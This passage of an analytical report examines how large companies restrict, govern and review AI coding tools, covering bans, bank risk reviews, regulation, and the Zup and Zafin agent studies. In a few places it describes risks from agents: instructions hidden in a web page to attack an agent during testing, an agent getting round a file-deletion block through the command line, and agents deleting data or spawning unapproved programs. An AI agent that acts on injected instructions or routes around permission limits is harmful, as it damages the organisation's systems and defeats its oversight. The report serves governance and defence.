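| Goldman Sachs | ChatGPT | AI coding trial for developers, March 2023; assistant for all staff, June 2025 | 1 month; 28 months |
| Samsung | ChatGPT and similar tools | Its own AI model, with a coding assistant, November 2023 | 6 months |
| Citigroup | ChatGPT | Plan to give AI tools to most of its 40,000 developers, October 2023 | 8 months |
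| JPMorgan | ChatGPT | In-house assistant built on OpenAI's models, summer 2024 | About 18 months |
| Apple | ChatGPT and Copilot | Programming software with Claude, for its own engineers, May 2025 | 24 months |

Developers often got AI back well before other staff. At Goldman the gap was more than two years. *Goldman Sachs Suddenly Goes A.I*, a summary of Argenti's CNBC interview, describes how the bank had not permitted generative AI and then began using it to write and test code. The summary gives the share of Goldman's code written by AI as around 40 percent, which is implausible for a tool it also describes as a proof of concept. Argenti had apparently said that some developers could generate up to 40 percent of their own code with AI.

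Most of these companies gave employees access to models through an internal system, or built their own model, rather than simply unblocking the ChatGPT website. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman's assistant gives staff access to several models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and that Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan also have internal tools. Samsung announced in November 2024 that about 60 percent of the software developers in its consumer devices division were using its coding assistant. It is less clear how much of Samsung's or Apple's original ban on outside chatbots still applies.

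The bans therefore usually ended with companies replacing the banned tools with approved ones. Their main effect was probably to delay adoption, as slower imitation does in the Bass model. For example, a JPMorgan analyst who could have used ChatGPT in early 2023 waited about a year and a half for an approved assistant. Apple's concern shifted from employees giving its secrets to AI companies in 2023 to employees spending too much on AI in 2026.

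The 2023 precedent may be less reassuring for coding agents. The main problem then was data leaving the company, which suppliers could largely solve with a contract. OpenAI began selling a business version of ChatGPT in August 2023 and promised not to train on customers' data. A contract can't stop an agent from deleting a database that it has permission to delete. Goldman's bankers could wait longer this time, because the bank would need a way to check the programs they make.

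### Stopping, pausing, narrowing or substituting?

The table covers the named restrictions from 2025 and 2026.

| Company and date | What it restricted | Reason given or reported | Alternative | Status when last reported | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, May 2025 | Cursor, Windsurf and similar tools | Data leaks | Trae | Wider rules since November 2026 | Substitution |
| Goldman Sachs, April 2026 | Claude for bankers in Hong Kong | Contract terms | ChatGPT and Gemini | In force | Substitution |
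| Microsoft, spring 2026 | Claude Code for most engineers | Reliance on outside AI | Copilot CLI | Still reducing use of Claude in October | Substitution |
| Meta, May 2026 | Claude Code and Codex for AI engineers | Training on rivals' outputs | Not reported | Reducing use of Claude in October | Narrowing |
| JPMorgan, June 2026 | Claude in Hong Kong | Not reported | Not reported | In force | Unclear |
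| Alibaba, July 2026 | Claude Code for all staff | Back-door risk | Qoder | In force | Substitution |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | Claude Code and GitHub's tools for most non-engineers | Productivity and risk | In-house assistant, for some of the work | In force | Narrowing |
| ByteDance, November 2026 | Outside AI on L4 code and documents | Data leaks | In-house tools | Taking effect in phases | Narrowing |
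| Apple, by November 2026 | Employees' spending on AI | Cost, judging by the measure | Use within the limit | In force | Spending limit |

None of the nine restrictions took AI coding tools away from a whole company. Four replaced one tool with another and three narrowed the use of a tool, although ByteDance's latest rules do both, because developers can presumably keep using Trae on L4 code. Data leaks or back doors were the main stated reason in only three cases, two of them at ByteDance. Risk was also part of the reason for Goldman's October decision. ByteDance, Goldman and the company in the third case all left their engineers with an AI coding tool.

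There appears to be no public report of a large company giving up AI coding tools altogether after adopting them, though it may have happened. Some total bans probably never made the news, since 20 percent of organisations in Checkmarx's 2025 survey forbade coding assistants. The survey did not separate companies that had withdrawn the tools from those that had never allowed them.

Some of these decisions ended access entirely for certain employees. A Goldman banker who built tools with Claude Code in July could no longer do so in November. Use also has the most room to spread among bankers, salespeople and managers, since nearly all professional developers already use agents. If many companies follow Goldman, coding agents could level off as a specialist tool, used heavily by engineers but little outside engineering. This is the most plausible way for the restrictions seen so far to contribute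 to a plateau, and JetBrains' figures would not show it because they cover only developers.

### Which companies end up in the news

Most of these cases became public through leaks, and employees have more reason to call a reporter about losing a favourite tool than about receiving a licence. If ten of 1,000 large companies restrict coding tools in a year and 200 give them to more staff, but newspapers cover five cases of each, readers will think restrictions are as common as expansions, when expansions are 20 times as common. Coverage would also miss companies that considered the tools and quietly decided against them, which would make reluctance to use the tools look less common than it is.

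The number of articles also overstates the evidence. The English, German and Chinese accounts of Goldman's October decision all rely on Bloomberg's reporting. 凤凰网科技's *消息称字节将大面积限制员工使用Claude、Codex等外部AI工具* (2026) attributes the ByteDance news to a leak published by another outlet, 大厂日爆, and other reports repeat the same quotations from Hong. A reader who saw a dozen headlines in early November could easily have thought restrictions were spreading, when two companies had changed their rules.

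These companies are unusual in how easily they can replace a banned tool. ByteDance, Alibaba and Microsoft all make coding tools, so they could ban a rival's product and give their developers one of their own the same day. Goldman and JPMorgan can afford to build internal assistants. A regional insurer with the same concerns has to find another supplier, run a downloadable model on its own machines, or go without. Ordinary companies are therefore probably less likely to replace a banned tool with their own than the table suggests, and could be more likely to go without.

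Companies' stated reasons for restricting AI coding tools are unreliable because they can overstate or understate security concerns. A company may cite security because it sounds more respectable than saying the tool was too expensive, or because it is a convenient reason to ban a competitor's product. A company that has had a leak may prefer to talk about productivity. A fairer count would start from a fixed list of companies, such as the 500 largest employers of software developers, and record each year who gained access to which tools, who lost it, and whether those who lost it had an alternative.

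## How risk review and governance shape adoption

Most decisions about AI coding tools never reach the news. A manager asks for a tool, and staff from security, legal and purchasing approve it, restrict its use or reject it. How long they take and what conditions they set can affect adoption as much as a ban.

### One request for a coding agent

Suppose the head of development at a European bank asks for a cloud-based coding agent for the bank's 500 developers. The order of the review steps varies between companies, but most of the checks in this example come from published guidance or from companies that have described their own controls.

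The manager first has to explain what the agent will do, for whom and on which systems. Reviewers can assess a request to "write tests and fix defects on the public website", but they send back a vague one such as "make developers faster", which causes a delay. The bank then sorts the code and data the agent would read by sensitivity, and scans the code for passwords left in it. If some of the material is too sensitive, the bank will probably approve a narrower use. It can exclude its payment system and approve the website, much as ByteDance kept outside tools away from material it grades L4.

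To check the supplier, legal and purchasing staff need the contract, a list of the supplier's subcontractors and a plan for leaving if the service fails. eu-LISA recommends contract terms that rule out training on logs. It also suggests suppliers that keep data in the EU, an option that both Microsoft and Amazon offer. If a supplier fails the check, the bank may reject that supplier without rejecting coding agents in general. The bank could instead run a downloadable model on its own machines, but it would have to buy the hardware, secure the system itself and accept liability for any incident. eu-LISA adds that such models receive updates less often, so their code may contain more flaws.

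In the security assessment, testers attack the agent in a sandbox, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, and examine every add-on that connects it to other systems. If they find a flaw that the supplier can fix, the bank delays approval until it is fixed. If only the add-ons fail, the bank can approve the agent without them. If the agent can't work without broad access to live systems, the bank has good reason to refuse it.

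The bank then tries the agent with 50 developers for three months. To learn much about the benefit, it needs to compare them with a similar group working without the agent, and to record time, cost and flaws for both groups. The bank may extend the trial if the results are unclear, or reject the agent for reasons unrelated to security if they are poor.

Permissions are easy to get wrong. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software-security non-profit, many developers let their agents act without asking, which gives the agents all of the developers' permissions. A team at Zup, a Brazilian software company, found that blocking one function, such as file deletion, achieved nothing if the agent could do the same thing through the command line (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026, *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup*). The bank therefore has to test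 what the agent can do with all its tools combined. If it can't restrict the agent reliably, it may approve the agent only if a person confirms each command.

A bank's auditors must be able to reconstruct what an agent did. Zup's agent, CodeGen, logs every function it calls and every response from the model. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zafin, which makes software for banks, gives each agent its own identity in the staff directory so that nobody can run one anonymously. Missing logs usually cause a delay while someone sets them up. For the code itself, eu-LISA recommends human review, scanners for common flaws and a check for outdated or invented packages. If the bank has too few reviewers, it can still approve the agent but limit how many changes developers make with it.

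A senior manager then accepts the remaining risk and signs the approval. Even after every check is complete, a request can stall if nobody has the authority to accept that risk, and more evidence won't shorten the delay. The company also has to renew the approval, typically every year and after any big change in the product. Without renewal, a 2022 approval of Copilot would now cover an agent. To renew an approval, reviewers need fresh test results, a list of incidents and proof that the original conditions still hold.

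Only a failure at renewal reduces existing use beyond the trial group. In the Bass model, it raises the dropout rate, while failures at earlier steps slow adoption or lower its ceiling. Even small refusal rates add up over many steps. If each of ten steps independently stopped one request in 20, only about 60 percent of requests would get through. Many more would get through if reviewers responded to most failures by delaying approval or narrowing the permitted use.

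### Which requirements bind

The law requires some of these checks. Under the EU's data protection regulation, the bank has to know which suppliers receive personal data. Since January 2025, banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU have also had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to Google's research programme with the same initials). The Act requires a bank to keep a register of its contracts for technology services and to assess each supplier before signing. The contract has to specify where the supplier processes data and when the bank can end it. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the bank also needs the right to audit the supplier and a plan for leaving that supplier.

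The same AI coding agent can face lighter requirements on a bank's marketing website than on its payment system, which gives the bank a legal reason to start with the website. The bank remains responsible for its obligations even when a supplier causes the problem.

In the United States, the three main federal bank regulators issued joint guidance in 2023 on managing supplier risk, from planning a relationship to ending it. The guidance is not law, but examiners can criticise a bank that manages its suppliers badly, so banks have reason to follow it. Neither the guidance nor the EU Act names or prohibits AI coding tools. Each bank therefore has to work out how general rules about suppliers apply to a coding agent, and a cautious bank may demand more than its supervisor would.

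US federal agencies used to need a standard form from software producers, vouching for their own security practices, before using certain outside software (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). In January, a memo from OMB, the White House budget office, made the form optional (*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, 2026). Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and set their own security policies, and they may use their contracts to require a list of software components. A company that sells to five agencies could now face five sets of terms, some of which might cover AI-written code.

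The form was based on the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST only recommends the framework, but it also suggests that buyers use it when dealing with suppliers, and a supplier must comply if its contract requires it. In December 2025, NIST released a draft update that it planned to finalize by the end of March 2026. The draft adds two practices, continuous improvement of the development process and reliable updates, preferably ones that customers can control. With that control, a company could wait a few days before installing a new version of a coding tool, which would have given it some protection against the tampered Amazon Q extension. NIST also has a supplement on AI, but *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* describes it as guidance for developing AI models, so it does not directly address companies that use a model to write code.

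NIST's *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until November, shows how to apply the framework. Its examples give people and programs only the access they need and use AI to automate building and releasing software, so NIST evidently considers AI compatible with secure development. NIST's partners on the project include Google, Microsoft, GitLab and Black Duck, which all sell products for this kind of work.

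The May 2026 guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies is also voluntary. CISA (2026), the US agency involved, warns that agents can gain privileges they should not have and that it may be unclear who is accountable for their actions. TechInformed reports that the guidance also covers risks from an agent's design and behaviour and from the structure of the wider system. A newsletter from the AI company TinyFish quotes the agencies' advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) says the agencies recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A bank that took this literally would keep agents away from much of its most important code, so its depth of use would level off early.

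In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI-generated code posed "intolerable risks" for many organisations, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*. At the same time, its chief executive, Richard Horne, urged security professionals to "seize the disruptive vibe coding opportunity", as Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports. By vibe coding he meant AI-assisted software development, and he wanted the industry to develop safeguards for it quickly. The Centre's warning is advice and does not bar private companies from using these tools. A reviewer could quote the Centre in support of either approving or refusing the bank's request.

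### What Zup and Zafin found

Zup's agent began outside the company's normal planning. In early 2024, the assistants on Zup's main development platform could suggest code but could not act on it. Turning them into agents would have taken large changes that did not fit the platform's schedule, so two developers built a prototype separately. They could test ideas with colleagues in days instead of quarters. The prototype became CodeGen, which Zup's developers now use every day.

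CodeGen has two main modes. In approval mode, the agent can read files freely but needs the developer to confirm every file edit and command. In autonomous mode, it works with few interruptions. Pinto and colleagues observed that developers usually started in approval mode and switched as they grew more confident. They consider this low-risk start critical to CodeGen's adoption. For complex tasks, the team later added a mode in which the agent presents a plan and waits for the developer to agree before it changes anything.

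Pinto and colleagues, who all work for Zup, do not report how many people use CodeGen, how many switched modes or how often the agent caused damage. They also have no comparison group, such as developers who had only autonomous mode. Some developers may have switched to autonomous mode because they were tired of confirming every step. If most developers end up there, approval is a temporary safeguard, and a company needs other limits in place by the time its developers rely on the agent most.

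Zafin's system, AIOS, manages agents and lets people step in when a request arrives, when the agent has a plan and when it has a result. Zafin reported using it on 49 real requests for improvements to two of its own products, one that calculates prices for banks and one that bankers use to negotiate deals.

| Average per request | Pricing product (30 requests) | Negotiation product (19 requests) | All 49 |
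|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effort saved | 38% | 76% | 53% |
| Rounds of work | 6.7 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Human interventions | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The savings are relative to developers' own estimates, checked by team leaders, of how much work each request would have taken without AIOS. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as METR's first trial showed. Zafin also did not measure quality, so later repairs could have used up some of the saved effort. The researchers all work for Zafin and include its chief technology officer and chief product officer.

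All 49 requests went through the same controls, so the study can't show whether those controls increased or reduced the savings. If agents without the controls would have saved 65 percent, the controls reduced Zafin's savings by 12 points. If extra mistakes would have limited the savings to 40 percent, the controls added 13 points. Daya and colleagues conclude that productivity and governance need not conflict, which is reasonable if the estimates are roughly right. They also recorded how long each request took from start to finish, which would have been a better guide to whether the controls slowed delivery, but they don't include those times in their results.

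### Brake or enabler?

Some people argue that governance slows adoption, while others argue that it allows wider adoption by making approval possible. The Zup and Zafin studies are consistent with both claims, and so is Black Duck's finding that respondents whose AI use was fully governed reported major gains more often.

Whether a review raises or lowers use depends largely on what the company would have done without it. Suppose the fictional bank spends one month on paperwork and three months on its trial with 50 developers, then gives the agent to all 500 for the remaining eight months of the year. The total is 4,150 developer-months of use. If the bank would otherwise have given everyone the agent on the first day, the total would have been 6,000, so the review cut use by 31 percent. But if nobody at the bank would have risked expanding the trial without formal approval, 50 developers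 would have used the agent for 11 months, a total of 550, so the review raised use more than sevenfold.

Risk review is most likely to increase adoption at banks and other regulated companies, which would often refuse to use the tools without it. It is more likely to slow adoption at a start-up whose developers would otherwise have installed the agent themselves. These effects could offset each other, so an average across all companies could show almost no effect even if governance mattered a great deal in both groups.

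The design of the rules matters too. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that the researchers built after a language model sorted the claims in 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review. According to the theory, changes wait longer if a person must approve every one, and the wait is shorter if only risky changes need human approval. The researchers have not tested this, and they acknowledge that vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell are overrepresented in their sources.

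A company could test the rival claims by introducing a faster review in some departments several months before others, an experiment that neither Zup nor Zafin ran. The company would then compare how long people in each group waited for access, how many requests reviewers refused, and how much people used the tools a year later.

### Unsanctioned use after a ban

Employees may keep using an AI tool after their company refuses to approve it. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 44 percent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61 percent had avoided revealing their use. These figures cover all kinds of AI, and breaking a policy could mean pasting the wrong document into an approved chatbot. They suggest that many people would ignore a ban, but they don't measure how much AI coding continues after one.

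Canale and Soulis also cite a model in which prohibiting employees' own AI tools leaves almost as much risk as taking no special measures. Suppose, for example, that a company bans an agent that 500 developers use, and 150 of them keep using it through personal accounts. Without a business contract, logs or limits on permissions, each of them might pose three times the original risk, so together they would pose as much risk as 450 developers did before the ban. The ban would then cut the number of users by 70 percent but the total risk by only 10 percent. If each remaining user posed more than about 3.3 times the original risk, the ban would increase the total risk.

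In a 2025 IBM study, organisations with a lot of unsanctioned AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach, but those organisations may also have had weaker security in general.

Agents could make the problem grow by leaving behind scripts and automations that nobody approved, some of which use AI to create more. Canale and Soulis model how the number of these programs changes as new ones are created and others are removed. Suppose every 100 unapproved programs generate ten more each month. If the company removes five of every 100 each month, the total grows by 5 percent a month even if employees add none themselves. If it removes 15, the total eventually levels off, at ten programs per employee if each employee adds one every two months. These rates are illustrative, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how fast such programs generate new ones.

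A company has to find unapproved programs before it can remove them. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers and tested it on one machine with 12 simulated agents and nine tasks that involved no AI. The detector found each agent in at least three of five runs and raised no false alarms. Two simpler rules based only on a program's behaviour each flagged four of the nine non-AI tasks, because ordinary development software also runs commands while connected to the internet. The researchers had corrected their detector after seeing some of these test results, so its results are probably too favourable.

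The detector also misses agents that are active only some of the time. One such agent showed up in 15 of 40 scans. At that rate, a single scan would have less than a 40 percent chance of catching an agent that a developer used all day, while eight hourly scans would have a 98 percent chance if the scans are independent. So although a detection can establish that an agent is on a machine, a clean scan can't rule one out. To learn how much use continues after a ban, a company would have to scan the same machines for some weeks before announcing the ban and for months afterwards.

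### How a queue for review can cause a plateau

Review was under pressure before agents arrived. ITPro cites research by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that found defects per line of code have stayed roughly constant while the amount of code in systems doubles every 42 months. At those rates, the number of defects also doubles about every 42 months.

Reviewers now check more of what agents write. In a sample of public GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of agents' merged changes received no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for changes written by people. These reviews may not be very independent, since the only reviewer for 40 percent of agents' changes was the developer who had started the agent.

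Suppose a company's developers make 200 code changes a week and its staff can review 250. Coding agents then raise the number of changes to 400, but staff can still review only 250, so the backlog grows by 150 a week. After ten weeks it stands at 1,500, and a new change waits six weeks for review. The company releases only 25 percent more changes than before, although its developers write twice as many.

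The table compares possible responses over ten weeks, assuming that 4 percent of changes contain a security flaw, that careful reviewers catch three-quarters of flaws and that automated checks catch half. Each week there are 100 sensitive changes, which contain three-quarters of the flaws, and 300 routine ones. When the company reviews by risk, staff check all the sensitive changes and 150 of the routine ones. The other 150 get only an automated check.

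| Response | Changes released in ten weeks | Flaws released |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (before agents) | 2,000 | 20 |
| Let the backlog grow | 2,500 | 25 |
| Limit output to 250 changes a week | 2,500 | 25 |
| Add enough reviewers for 400 a week | 4,000 | 40 |
| Automate the check of 150 changes a week, chosen at random | 4,000 | 55 |
| Review by risk | 4,000 | 45 |
| Rush all 400 reviews and catch only half the flaws | 4,000 | 80 |

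Limiting output releases the fewest flaws, but repairs to existing flaws then compete with new features for the same 250 review slots. Developers may also combine several changes into one to stay under the limit, which makes each review harder. Adding reviewers keeps the share of flawed changes the same. If one person can review 25 changes a week, the company needs to add six reviewers to its current ten. The new reviewers would catch fewer flaws if they didn't know the code well. Some of the developers whom Agarwal and colleagues quote also find long sessions of reviewing AI-written code exhausting.

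Automated checks are cheaper, but the company releases any flaws they miss. They are unlikely to catch the access mistakes that Wu and colleagues found, because a scanner has no information about who should see which data. Reviewing by risk is nearly as safe as hiring six people, as long as staff sort the changes correctly. If staff mislabelled ten sensitive changes a week as routine and ran only the automated check on them, the company would release about three more flaws over ten weeks.

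Rushing is the worst response in the table, and it can happen without anyone choosing it. Agarwal and colleagues theorize that a heavier load leads people to review less thoroughly, so they learn less about the code and become worse at reviewing it later.

A company that limits output, or lets the backlog grow, can reach a plateau without banning anything. Its releases rise from 200 to 250 a week and stop there, however good the agents become. Developers whose finished work waits six weeks for review have little reason to start more, so tokens per developer and the agents' share of released code would probably level off as well. Every developer would still have a licence and would report using agents in a survey. In CircleCI's records, more unmerged work did not lead to faster delivery, which fits this pattern, though slow testing could also explain it.

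Such a plateau lasts only as long as review capacity stays the same. If better tools let the same staff review 20 percent more each year, capacity would grow from 250 to 300, then 360, and pass 400 in the third year. The company's use of agents would look flat for a few quarters and then grow again.

Security concerns may also be only part of the cause, because reviewers look for ordinary bugs and poor design as well. If security checks take up a fifth of the reviewers' time, the same staff could review about 310 changes a week without them. Security would then account for about 60 of the 150 changes that join the queue each week, and the other 90 would join it even at a company with no security concerns.
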